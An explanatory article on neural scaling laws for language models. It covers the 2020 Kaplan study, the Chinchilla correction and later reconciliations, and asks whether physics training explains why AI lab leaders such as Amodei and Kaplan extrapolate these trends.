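# Physics-trained AI lab leaders and the extrapolation of scaling trends

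## What is straight-line extrapolation, and which AI lab leaders trained as physicists?

Straight-line extrapolation means fitting a straight line to past measurements and extending it to predict future values. In artificial intelligence, the best-known lines plot the errors of language models against the computing power used to train them. The points fall close to a line over a very wide range, and since about 2020 several leaders of AI companies have used that line to predict what larger models would be able to do. Some of the most prominent trained as physicists, including Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Two of his co-founders, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, led the research behind the most influential of these graphs while working with OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT. They and their colleagues published it in 2020 as *Scaling Laws for Neural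 Language Models*.

Forecasts of this kind usually contain three claims: that error falls predictably as training grows, that a model with lower error can do more, and that a specific ability will therefore arrive by a specific date. The second claim can be false even if the first is true, and the date can be badly wrong even if both are true.

### What the graphs measure

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers, determine these probabilities. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts each token in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly so that the model would have given the actual next tokens a higher probability.

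A second stage, reinforcement learning (RL), rewards the model for doing tasks well. In one version, which Amodei helped to invent at OpenAI, people choose which of the model's outputs they prefer, and the model learns to produce more like those. He explained this method in an interview with the investor Anjney Midha, Amodei and Midha (2023), *Improving AI*. Other versions reward the model for answering a mathematics problem correctly or writing a program that passes its tests. The 2020 graphs cover only pretraining.

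Their vertical axis shows loss, the average error of the next-token predictions. For a text of T tokens the formula is

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually appeared. Perfect prediction would score zero. A loss of 3 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of e⁻³, or about 5%, which leaves it as uncertain as someone choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. That figure of 20 is the model's perplexity, and since loss is its logarithm, some authors report loss as log-perplexity; Chang, in *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, a set of university lecture slides, gives the two formulas side by side.

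The horizontal axis shows compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. Kaplan and colleagues estimate it at six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with a billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. The same amount of compute could train a model twice the size on half as much text.

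### Why a power law is straight, and what it costs

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. For loss and compute, Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.05, provided that the model is the best size for the budget and does not run short of text:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is compute and C₀ is a constant that depends on details such as how the researchers split text into tokens. Taking the logarithm of both sides gives log L = 0.05 log C₀ − 0.05 log C, the equation of a straight line with a slope of −0.05. On ordinary axes, the same relation is a curve that drops sharply and then seems to level off. Logarithmic axes straighten it because equal distances along them represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 1,000 to 10,000.

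An exponent of 0.05 is small. The table follows an imaginary model that starts with a loss of 3.

| Compute, relative to the start | Share of the loss remaining | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.00 |
| 10 | 89% | 2.67 |
| 100 | 79% | 2.38 |
| 1,000 | 71% | 2.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 1.50 |

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11%, so the absolute reduction shrinks, from 0.33 for the first increase to 0.18 for the sixth. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. At constant prices, a developer who had spent a million dollars on the first model would have to spend a trillion dollars to halve its loss.

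The straight line gives a good idea of a larger model's loss before anyone pays to train it. That can reassure an engineer deciding whether to go ahead, but an accountant would see a bill that grows tenfold for each modest improvement. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, Lu (2026) argues that the laws make progress predictable despite these diminishing returns. Lu also points out that compute in these formulas is an abstraction that leaves out most of what happens in the machines. The laws don't set the price of an operation, so faster chips or better software can make the next tenfold increase in compute much cheaper than the last.

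The line cannot continue for ever, because some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable even in principle. Some error, which researchers call the irreducible loss, would remain however large the model and its data became. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the upper end of their data, but wrote that the trend must flatten before it reaches zero. Tom Henighan, another physicist on that paper, then led a study of images, video and mathematical problems. He summarises the result on his website as a power law plus a constant, so the power law applies only to the reducible part of the loss. If 1 of the imaginary model's 3 units were irreducible and the exponent stayed at 0.05, a million times the compute would bring the loss down to 2, whereas the plain power law gives 1.5.

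Such formulas are hard to tell apart over a short range. The first three tenfold increases in the table lower the loss by 0.33, 0.29 and 0.26, which are close enough that a researcher with noisy data might reasonably conclude that every tenfold increase lowers it by a fixed amount. That rule would bring the loss to zero after a little more than ten steps, which is impossible, so a good linear fit over three steps is weak evidence of what the loss will be at the tenth.

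### Three kinds of line

People who argue from "the scaling curves" may have any of three graphs in mind.

One shows loss against compute in controlled runs. The researchers train a series of models themselves, on the same text, and score them on the same test. They choose how much compute each model gets, so they know what differs between one point and the next. Anyone with enough computers can repeat the exercise, and many have. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, in *A Hitchhiker’s Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, gathered results for 485 published models and estimated more than 1,000 scaling laws. The pattern predates large language models. The survey *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) traces it back to work by Banko and Brill in 2001 on telling apart easily confused words, and includes a 2016 study of speech recognition with Amodei as first author, in which the error rate followed a power law as the training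 data grew. The survey also criticizes how researchers do the fitting. Of the more than 50 papers it covers, 45 describe their trend with a power law, and most leave out details that another group would need to reproduce the result.

A second graph plots capability against date, showing a calendar trend. Each point is a model that a company released, and between one point and the next the company may have changed the data, algorithms, chips and budget all at once. The date stands in for everything that changed and does not itself cause any improvement. No one can rerun 2023 with half the investment to measure the effect of the money.

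The vertical axis is also a problem, because capability has no natural unit. Forecasters may use the score on one benchmark (a standard test), a capability index that combines many benchmarks, or a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. This choice can determine whether the line is straight. If a model family halves its errors every year, its error rate forms a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but when the same results are plotted as the percentage of correct answers, they go from 50 to 75 to 87.5, and progress appears to slow.

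Another trend line plots spending against date. In the September 2023 interview with Midha, Amodei said the most expensive models then cost about $100 million, give or take a factor of two. He expected models costing around $1 billion in 2024, and several billion, perhaps even $10 billion, in 2025. That trend depends on what investors and customers decide to do. If the scaling laws also held, he said, capabilities would increase hugely. With an exponent of 0.05, a hundredfold rise in compute lowers loss by about 21%, so the capability forecast depends almost entirely on how much more capable a model becomes when its loss drops by a fifth.

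Revenue trends can also change for reasons unrelated to scaling laws. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's application to sell shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic's very fast growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, and puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If the slowdown lasted, it could delay when anyone can afford the next larger training run, though it would not change the relation between compute and loss.

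Of the three lines, only the one from controlled runs comes close to the kind of measured regularity that physicists work with, and it has been measured only over a finite range and for a particular way of training. The other two are closer to economic history. They may be good guides to next year, but expecting them to stay straight requires a different justification.

### The weak and the strong scaling hypothesis

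The weak form of the scaling hypothesis is that bigger models trained with more compute will keep getting better. Few people in the industry now dispute this. The essay *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), which draws on practical experience of training models, calls it obviously true at some level and the foundation of the whole AI industry, but argues that scaling is less simple in practice.

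The strong form of the scaling hypothesis is that training with known methods at greater scale is enough, or nearly enough, to reach general intelligence, meaning roughly the ability to do most of the intellectual work that people do. People who refer to "the scaling hypothesis" without qualification generally mean this form. A graph of loss cannot establish it without a further argument that predicting the next token well enough requires general intelligence.

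Amodei made a version of that argument to Midha, saying that predicting the next word is so rich an objective that scaling it up "just absolutely has to work". For example, to predict the last line of a proof reliably, a model must in some sense be able to follow the proof. He also said that the scaling laws would bring amazing improvements even if no one improved the algorithms from then on. This is close to the strong form but not quite the same, because he added that he did expect new architectures (designs for the model's internal layout) and that they would make models cheaper to run. A sceptic can accept everything he says about the loss curve and still reply that the loss is an average over billions of tokens. It may fall a long way through improvements in spelling, style and common facts, while the few tokens most important to a proof remain as hard to predict as before.

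### Who trained in what

Amodei is only partly a physicist by training. He began as a physics undergraduate and told Midha that he had not thought about AI until he looked closely at Moore's law, the trend over time in the number of transistors on a chip, and read the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He then chose to study the brain because it was the closest thing to an intelligence that he could investigate. His doctorate, from Princeton, is in physics. According to the Hertz Foundation's *Dario Amodei, PhD*, a page about a former fellow, he worked on statistical models of neural circuits and built devices to record from neurons. After doing medical research at Stanford, he worked on speech recognition at Baidu, then moved to Google and OpenAI.

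Kaplan had a far more conventional physics career. He took a bachelor's degree in physics and mathematics at Stanford and a doctorate in high-energy physics at Harvard, and spent 15 years as an academic theorist, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jared Kaplan, PhD*. His thesis was on holography, the idea that a theory of gravity in a region of space can be rewritten as a theory without gravity in one fewer dimension. McCandlish also worked on holography. He studied physics and mathematics at Brandeis, as he wrote in a student profile, *Samuel Russel McCandlish* (2012), and his Stanford thesis, *Depth perception in holography* (2017), is about how the missing dimension is encoded. Kaplan is now Anthropic's chief science officer and McCandlish its chief architect.

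Henighan trained as an experimental physicist. He studied engineering physics at Ohio State and received his doctorate from Stanford in 2016. His thesis, *Couplings of phonons to light and one another studied with LCLS*, was about vibrations in solids (LCLS is an X-ray laser). He worked on scaling laws at OpenAI and became one of Anthropic's first employees, though he is not a co-founder.

Midha said in 2023 that four of Anthropic's first seven co-founders had backgrounds in physics. Amodei did not correct him, and explained the hiring of physicists as a search for raw talent in a young field. Neither of them named the four. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also counts seven co-founders. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists them as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Kaplan, McCandlish, Chris Olah and Jack Clark. Dario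 Amodei, Kaplan and McCandlish hold doctorates in physics. It is unclear who the fourth was meant to be.

Outside Anthropic, xAI founder Elon Musk has a bachelor's degree in physics from the University of Pennsylvania and another in business from its Wharton School, according to Tesla. The university dates the physics degree to 1997, though Musk has at times given 1995, Snopes found. He did not go on to do physics research, so his case is little evidence of the effect of research training. OpenAI also has physicists, including Dan Roberts, who earned a doctorate at MIT and became a core contributor to the company's o1 model, according to *OpenAI Researcher Dan Roberts on What Physics Can Teach Us About AI*, published by his former employer, Sequoia.

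Other AI lab leaders trained in other fields. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, studied computer science at Stanford and left without a degree. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist for years, has a doctorate in computer science from Toronto. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind studied computer science at Cambridge. He then took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at University College London, on memory and imagination, a subject closer to Amodei's than Kaplan's was.

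## How was the 2020 scaling law measured, and what did it get wrong?

Kaplan and colleagues trained many transformers, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, ranging in size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They used between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They measured each model's loss on pages kept out of training, then looked for formulas that would predict it from the model's size, the amount of text and the compute.

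"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" left embeddings out of its count of each model's size. Embeddings are a table that turns every possible token into a list of numbers for the model's layers to work on. Leaving the table out put nearly all the models on the same curve, whereas deep and shallow models fell on different curves when it was included. This choice later turned out to explain much of what was wrong with the paper's most influential advice, though it had seemed harmless at the time.

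### Three power laws and a spending rule

The experiments produced three formulas, in which N₀, D₀ and C₀ are constants:

loss = (N₀ / N)^0.076, for N parameters

loss = (D₀ / D)^0.095, for D tokens of text

loss = (C₀ / C)^0.050, for compute C

To measure the effect of size, the researchers trained models of different sizes on the whole collection of text until each had almost stopped improving. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. To measure the effect of data, they trained a 36-layer model on larger and larger portions of the text, stopping each run when the loss on unseen pages no longer fell. Doubling the text cut the loss by about 6%. The shape of the model hardly mattered, so a single line could relate loss to size and be extended to larger models. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

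Compute was harder to handle, because the same amount can train a small model on a lot of text or a large one on little. For each amount of compute, the researchers chose the model with the lowest loss. A line fitted to these points had an exponent of 0.057. But nearly all the runs had processed text in batches of about half a million tokens, which wastes compute when the run is short. The researchers estimated how much compute each run would have needed with smaller batches and fitted the line again, which gave 0.050. They recommended this second line for predictions, so the best-known line in the field is based partly on estimates of compute.

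The same analysis led to a rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.73, and the amount of text only as compute to the power 0.27. With 100 times more compute, a developer should make the model about 29 times larger and give it only 3.5 times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues wrote, "Big models may be more important than big data." They also advised stopping training while the loss was still about 10% above the level at which it would settle. They calculated that this would reach a given loss with 65% less compute than the usual practice of training until the loss had almost settled.

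### Where the formulas contradict each other

Kaplan and colleagues said that the trend must flatten eventually, and they also calculated a point at which their own formulas could not all be true. Under their spending rule, the amount of text grows roughly as compute to the power 0.26 (they round the exponent slightly differently here). Their data formula gives the lowest loss possible with a given amount of text. Together, these imply that the lowest possible loss falls as compute grows, with an exponent of 0.26 × 0.095, or about 0.025. The compute formula has the loss falling with an exponent of 0.050, twice as large, so it eventually predicts a loss lower than the text allows.

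"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" puts the crossing of its compute and data trends at about 10⁴ petaflop-days (8.6 × 10²³ operations), with a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7. It warns that these figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Recalculating with the paper's rounded exponents and constants moves the crossing to about 10⁵ petaflop-days, so rounding alone can cause an error that large.

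The obvious interpretation was that the formulas would fail at or before the crossing. The researchers also conjectured, more boldly, that a transformer would by then have extracted all the reliable information in the text, making 1.7 a rough estimate of the irreducible loss. They described the crossing as many orders of magnitude away, but the industry reached it in compute only about two years later. DeepMind used 5.76 × 10²³ operations to train its Gopher model, which was well within the margin of error for the crossing.

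The same passage contains a clue to what had gone wrong. The formulas required the training text to grow as compute to the power 0.54 to limit overfitting, which happens when a model learns peculiarities of its training text that don't carry over to new text. That exponent is twice the one in the spending rule, and in hindsight it was a much better guide to how fast the text should grow.

### The Chinchilla correction

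Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind revisited the question with larger models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate the best division of compute between model size and training data.

One method followed the loss throughout each run and recorded which model was ahead at each level of compute. It gave exponents of 0.50 for parameters and 0.50 for text. Another fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and found the size at the bottom of the resulting valley in the loss. The exponents were 0.49 and 0.51. The remaining method fitted a formula to all the final losses:

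loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here E is the irreducible loss, the next term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the last is the penalty for too little text. Compute is about 6 × N × D, so for a fixed amount of compute, a larger N means a smaller D. Loss is lowest where making the model slightly larger would reduce the first penalty by as much as it would increase the second, so the best N grows as compute to the power β / (α + β). The fitted values gave exponents of 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for text. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to data recovered from the same study and got 0.51 for parameters, which agrees better with the other two methods.

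With exponents of one half, 100 times more compute should be used to train a model 10 times larger on 10 times as much text. The gap between this rule and the 2020 rule widens as compute increases. With a million times more compute, the model should be about 24,000 times larger under the 2020 rule, but only 1,000 times larger under the new one.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute budget as Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla also took less compute to run because it was smaller. By the same calculation, a model with the 175 billion parameters of OpenAI's GPT-3 should have trained on about 4 trillion tokens,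 but GPT-3 trained on 300 billion.

The test was persuasive, but DeepMind had only two comparable runs at that scale and had also changed the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed some curvature in the trend at their highest compute budgets, and warned that even their rule might recommend models that were too large.

The mistake in the 2020 rule had little effect on the loss. With the refitted constants, the formula gives Gopher a loss of 2.00 and Chinchilla 1.97, a difference of just over 1%. A reduction of that size would otherwise take a bit more than twice the compute. That much extra compute costs a great deal of money, but it would be hard to see on a graph that spans eight powers of ten. Kaplan and colleagues had found that a model could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.2 times the ideal size and need no more than 20% extra compute. Because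 the loss changes so little near the best size, they could draw a good line through the losses and still get the best size badly wrong.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which controls how far the optimizer changes the parameters at each step. Engineers usually raise it at the start of a run (the warmup) and then lower it gradually (the decay). The 2020 runs mostly used one long schedule, so if a model reached its best stopping point early, its learning rate had hardly begun to decay, and its loss was higher than it would have been with a shorter schedule. That would make short training look like a bad choice. The explanation was reasonable, but Hoffmann and colleagues showed only that a badly matched schedule raises the loss, not that it changes the rule for dividing compute between model size and training data.

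Two groups investigated the disagreement in 2024. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the 2020 procedure and then corrected it one step at a time, using more than 900 training runs on two collections of web text. The researchers started from the version without the batch-size correction, which had given an exponent of 0.88 in 2020.

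| Procedure | Model-size exponent, OpenWebText2 | Model-size exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 method | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Also count the last layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also match the decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every possible token. The 2020 study had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so this layer takes a lot of compute even when the rest of the model is small. In the 2024 runs, leaving it out of the count understated the compute by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. Small models therefore seemed to need far less compute than they did and looked like the best choice at low compute budgets, which made the recommended model size climb too steeply as budgets rose.

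The warmup also distorted the results at small compute budgets. It lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the ideal length of an entire run for many small models. These models needed extra training text just to finish the warmup, so the optimal amount of text looked too high at small budgets and seemed to grow only slowly as budgets increased. Batches of half a million tokens caused a similar problem, since a short run allowed only a few hundred weight updates.

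Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed matching the learning-rate decay to each run, but this moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. Porian and colleagues then reached about 0.5 without any decay, once they had tuned the other settings. Decay still produced better models, but it wasn't the main reason for the disagreement. The largest model Porian and colleagues trained had 901 million parameters, so their results help explain the 2020 study but are a much weaker test of the Chinchilla rule at the scale where it was first applied.

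Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, did most of their work with algebra. If a network's depth grows along with its width, the parameters in its layers grow roughly as the cube of the width, while the embedding table grows only in proportion to it. They fitted this relation to DeepMind's models:

total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N leaves out the embeddings. When N is about 10 million, the embeddings make up half of the model. At 10 billion they are about 1%, and the choice of count no longer matters.

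Pearce and Song then assumed that the Chinchilla formula was true and calculated what the 2020 team would have seen. They simulated 20 models with 790 to 1.58 billion parameters, left embeddings out of the parameter counts, and fitted a power law. The exponent for model size was 0.74 with the original Chinchilla constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones, compared with the 0.73 published in 2020. In a small experiment with real models of up to 4.6 million parameters, they got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

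Other researchers have since put more emphasis on tuning. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried six ways of counting parameters in models of 4 million to 34 million parameters, and every one gave a reasonable scaling law. The number of combinations of settings they tried at each size mattered much more. Trying 4 or 16 combinations gave no usable law, 64 gave a rough one, and 256 gave an accurate one.

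This seems to contradict Pearce and Song because Lourie and colleagues judged a law by how well it predicted the loss, whereas Pearce and Song were concerned with the model size it recommends. The recommended size can change by a factor of four while the predicted loss changes by about 1%, as with Gopher and Chinchilla. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) also found that they could reproduce the disagreement between the two rules by including or excluding the embeddings, even in networks with only two layers.

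In 2020 the rule seemed to have independent support. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that the best model size also grew as compute to the power of about 0.7 for images, video and mathematical problems. They took this as strong evidence that training data, whether text or another kind, should grow more slowly than model size. But Porian and colleagues point out that this study used the same long warmup and the same way of counting compute as the original one, so the agreement between them did little to expose an error in the method.

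### How a missing constant bends the line

None of the three formulas from 2020 includes a constant term for the irreducible loss. A plain power law fitted the points well without one, but over a limited range it can do so even when the true constant is large.

Suppose that the true loss is 1.8 + 2 × C^(−0.15), so that the irreducible part is 1.8. A researcher who measures only the first hundredfold increase in compute and draws a straight line on logarithmic axes would get the following:

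| Compute | True loss | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.80 | 3.80 |
| 10 | 3.22 | 3.26 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| 10,000 | 2.30 | 2.07 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.05 | 1.52 |

Within the measured range, the line is off by at most 0.05. Kaplan and colleagues saw the loss vary by 0.02 to 0.05 between otherwise similar runs, so the researcher would have no reason to suspect a problem. Yet the line's exponent is 0.066, less than half the true value of 0.15, so it understates how fast the avoidable error shrinks. By the last row, it also predicts a total loss lower than any model could reach.

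The 2020 study seems to have underestimated how quickly loss falls as compute grows. The Chinchilla formula implies that the reducible part of the loss falls with compute at an exponent of 0.155, or 0.178 with the refitted constants. When Pearce and Song removed the constant for irreducible loss, left out the embeddings and used only the smaller models, the exponents dropped to 0.066 and 0.069, not far from the 2020 study's unadjusted 0.057. Barkeshli and colleagues likewise report that omitting the irreducible loss can easily reduce an exponent to less than half its proper value.

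The missing constant also explains why language seemed to improve far more slowly with compute than images, video and mathematics. Henighan and colleagues included a constant for those three and found compute exponents between 0.10 and 0.19. For language they could not get a meaningful estimate of the constant, so they left it out and found an exponent of 0.048. Once researchers put the constant back, the exponent for language falls within the same range as the others.

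Earlier work had already used the constant. Around 1990, physicists applying the statistical mechanics of disordered materials to simple neural networks derived learning curves in which error falls as a power of the number of examples. In 1993 Corinna Cortes and colleagues at Bell Labs used a power law plus a constant to predict, from small training sets, how well a classifier would do on large ones. Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found power laws in translation, language, images and speech in 2017, and expected each curve to flatten out at an irreducible error. Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues published a joint formula for model size and data in 2019, a few months before the OpenAI study. Lourie and colleagues credit them with the form that the Chinchilla study later made popular.

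The Baidu team's earlier work also conflicted with the 2020 rule for dividing compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the Baidu team had found that data should grow faster than model size, while their own results showed that it should grow more slowly. The Chinchilla result, that the two should grow at the same rate, falls between these findings.

The constant is hard to fit because small runs contain little information about it. One remedy is to subtract each loss from the one before, which cancels the constant. In the example above, the first two drops are 0.584 and 0.414, and their ratio is 1.41, or 10^0.15, which recovers the true exponent. But if the middle run's loss is 0.02 too high, the same calculation gives an exponent of 0.11 and an irreducible loss of 1.36, and if it is 0.02 too low, the results are 0.19 and 2.07.

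Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, start from this kind of subtraction and build a more elaborate fit. They tested its predictions on models held back from the fit. The average error was 5.89% for Pythia, a public series of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and 10.22% for the versions of Pythia trained on text without duplicates. The models were the same sizes, so removing duplicates was enough to make the predictions much less accurate. Zhao and Ren also analysed 245 runs from the Chinchilla study. Small pilot runs gave an exponent of 0.67 for the growth of model size, which their corrections lowered to 0.56 and then 0.53. Extrapolating from small runs can therefore still favour models that are too large, even with the data behind the new rule.

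Barkeshli and colleagues found that the Chinchilla formula often fits losses significantly worse than general-purpose regression does, and they recommend abandoning it. The formula adds the penalty for too few parameters to the penalty for too little text. The 2020 study had combined the two inside a bracket and raised the total to a power, so that a shortage of one changed the benefit of having more of the other. *Skaling* (2026) brings back that bracket, with Chinchilla-style exponents. On a set of training runs called Farseer, the new formula cut the error in extrapolating to larger models by about two thirds, though it barely reduced the error in the most distant predictions (from 2.46 to 2.32). When fitted to only a restricted selection of the runs, it cut the error in the most distant predictions by a factor of six.

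### Does theory predict where the line ends?

Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no solid theory to explain their formulas, which made it hard to know when to trust the formulas. Later in 2020, Utkarsh Sharma and Kaplan suggested that a network divides up the space in which its data lie, and that a larger network can divide it more finely. On this account, the number of dimensions of that space determines the slope of the scaling law, and performance keeps improving with size as long as there is enough data to reveal finer detail.

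Yasaman Bahri, Kaplan and other colleagues extended the idea to cases where either the model or the dataset is too small. If a developer increases only one, the loss levels off at a value determined by the other. Developers can avoid this plateau, at least while more text is available.

In 2022, Alexander Maloney, Dan Roberts (the physicist who later went to OpenAI) and James Sully described a less avoidable way for the trend to end. They built a simplified model that they could solve mathematically. In it, the loss follows a power law because the patterns in the data already follow one. A few patterns account for much of the variation, and a long tail of weaker patterns accounts for the rest. When the tail runs out, the loss reaches a plateau. If language works the same way, researchers could in principle predict where the trend will end by studying the text itself.

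Barkeshli and colleagues showed that a power law in the loss need not come from one in the data. They generated sequences by walking at random around a network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, which contained no power law of any kind, and trained small transformers to predict the next point. The loss still followed power laws, which fitted about 7 times better than an exponential curve when the model size varied and about 24 times better when the amount of data varied. The exponents were much steeper than those for language, so the experiment doesn't show that language models improve for the same reason. But if the scaling trend in language models doesn't come from a power law in the data, then finding where the data's tail ends would not reveal where the trend will stop.

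For ordinary text, estimates of the irreducible loss still come from the fits. The estimate is 1.69 with the original Chinchilla constants and 1.82 with the refitted ones. Chinchilla was either 0.23 or 0.16 above the lowest possible loss, depending on which analysis of the same experiments is right.

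## Does training in physics explain the habit?

In *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, Kaplan (2025) told an audience of young founders that physicists learn to look at the big picture and ask "really dumb things". In the 2010s people kept saying that big data was important, so he asked how big it should be and how much it helped. When AI researchers told him that learning converged exponentially, he asked whether they were sure and whether it could be a power law instead.

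Whether a model's error falls exponentially or follows a power law makes a large difference to predictions of its later error. Suppose the error falls from 1 to 0.5 between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of training. If it is falling exponentially, it halves every 1,000 steps and reaches about 0.002 at step 10,000. If it follows a power law, it halves only when the number of steps doubles, and at step 10,000 it is still 0.1, about fifty times higher. Both curves pass through the first two points, so a researcher who hasn't asked which one applies has little idea how much more training to pay for.

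Knowing the slope also helps researchers judge new methods. Kaplan calls a better slope the holy grail, because its advantage grows with compute. Raising the exponent from 0.050 to 0.055 has the same effect as using about 1.6 times as much compute after a hundredfold increase in scale, and about four times as much after a millionfold increase.

He says physics gave him this habit of asking but not much technique. He didn't apply quantum field theory to AI. Approximations that physicists already knew for very large matrices were somewhat useful. But he thinks interpretability, the study of how a network works inside, is more like neuroscience than physics.

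Kaplan's rule of thumb is that a relation that holds over many orders of magnitude will probably hold for a long way further. When a scaling law seems to fail, he first suspects a mistake in the model's training. Physics has examples for and against this rule. The same law of gravitation covers falling apples and the orbits of planets, but a spring stretches in proportion to the load only until someone overloads it. In his interview with Sequoia, Roberts gave the example of the ideal gas law, joking that it is ideal because it is wrong. Physicists know how to calculate the corrections. Training in physics teaches people to look for straight-line trends, but it should also teach them that many of these trends end.

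Kaplan compared scaling laws to thermodynamics in an earlier interview, Nature and Science Podcast's *Looking Back at AI Scaling with Anthropic Co-Founder Jared Kaplan* (2023). He said that networks and datasets are so large that a kind of law of large numbers makes the results consistent. That can explain why the average loss over billions of tokens hardly changes between measurements, but not why it falls along a power law as the model grows or where it will stop falling.

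In the same interview, Kaplan gave another reason for his confidence. AI research was known for its failed promises in the 1960s and 1970s of machines smarter than people, and its researchers had become afraid to make ambitious claims. As a physicist, he said, he had none of that "collective trauma" and could look at the field with fresh eyes. The podcast dates the conversation to 2023, but he talks about GPT-3, from 2020, as the most recent model, so he may have said this before ChatGPT made people more optimistic about AI.

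A chemist or an economist would have been just as new to the field, so this is an argument for being an outsider. It also fits badly with what he said in 2025, because the field's history had made him sceptical too. When friends first told him that AI was becoming important, he didn't believe them, partly because people had already been working on it for 50 years.

### Amodei's account

Amodei hardly mentions physics when he explains how he came to believe in scaling. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, that he had read Kurzweil by about 2005 but thought the AI of the day was nowhere close. He changed his mind because of AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012.

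By then Amodei had left theoretical physics. He moved to biology at Princeton after his father died of a rare illness in 2006, according to Kantrowitz (2025), in *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. When he applied to Baidu, the Chinese search company, in 2014, the team regarded him as a biologist, and the quality of his code persuaded one of its members, Greg Diamos.

Baidu asked Amodei and his colleagues to build the best speech recognition system they could, and gave them plenty of data and chips. He contrasts this with being a postdoctoral researcher, who has to invent something to get noticed. He tried the simplest experiments, such as adding layers, training for longer or adding data, and kept seeing the same patterns. He calls it beginner's luck, because he didn't know that other researchers weren't thinking this way.

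Amodei at first assumed the pattern was peculiar to speech. Then Sutskever told him, "the models, they just want to learn", which he took to mean that the pattern was general, and between 2014 and 2017 he saw it again in robotics and in Dota, a video game. Patel asked why he had extrapolated from this when so many others had not. Amodei said he didn't know and that it might have been random. Physics came up in the interview mainly as a possible after-the-fact explanation of why scaling works. Amodei suggested that larger models capture more of a long tail of weak patterns, but said he was hand-waving.

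Amodei set out his view in a memo, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he dates to 2017. He described it from memory in another interview, Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, in early 2026. The hypothesis is that clever new techniques matter little and seven things matter a lot. The first four are raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, and the length of training. The fifth is an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting the next token or earning a reward for reaching a goal. The last two concern normalisation and conditioning, which keep the numbers inside a network from growing or shrinking out of control.

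As he describes it, the memo is a claim about which inputs matter in games and robotics as well as language, and it contains no equation and no date. He considers it basically the same as "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. A reader could accept every item on the list without knowing how much better a model would become with ten times the compute, which is what Kaplan measured.

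All these accounts date from after scaling had succeeded, and people who turned out to be right are not the most reliable sources on how sure they were beforehand. In 2023 Amodei told his and Midha's audience that he and his colleagues "really, really believed" GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, was the start of something amazing. In 2026 he told Patel that it had been a 50/50 thing when he saw the scaling in 2019. He may have been talking about larger language models in the first case and about matching human experts in the second.

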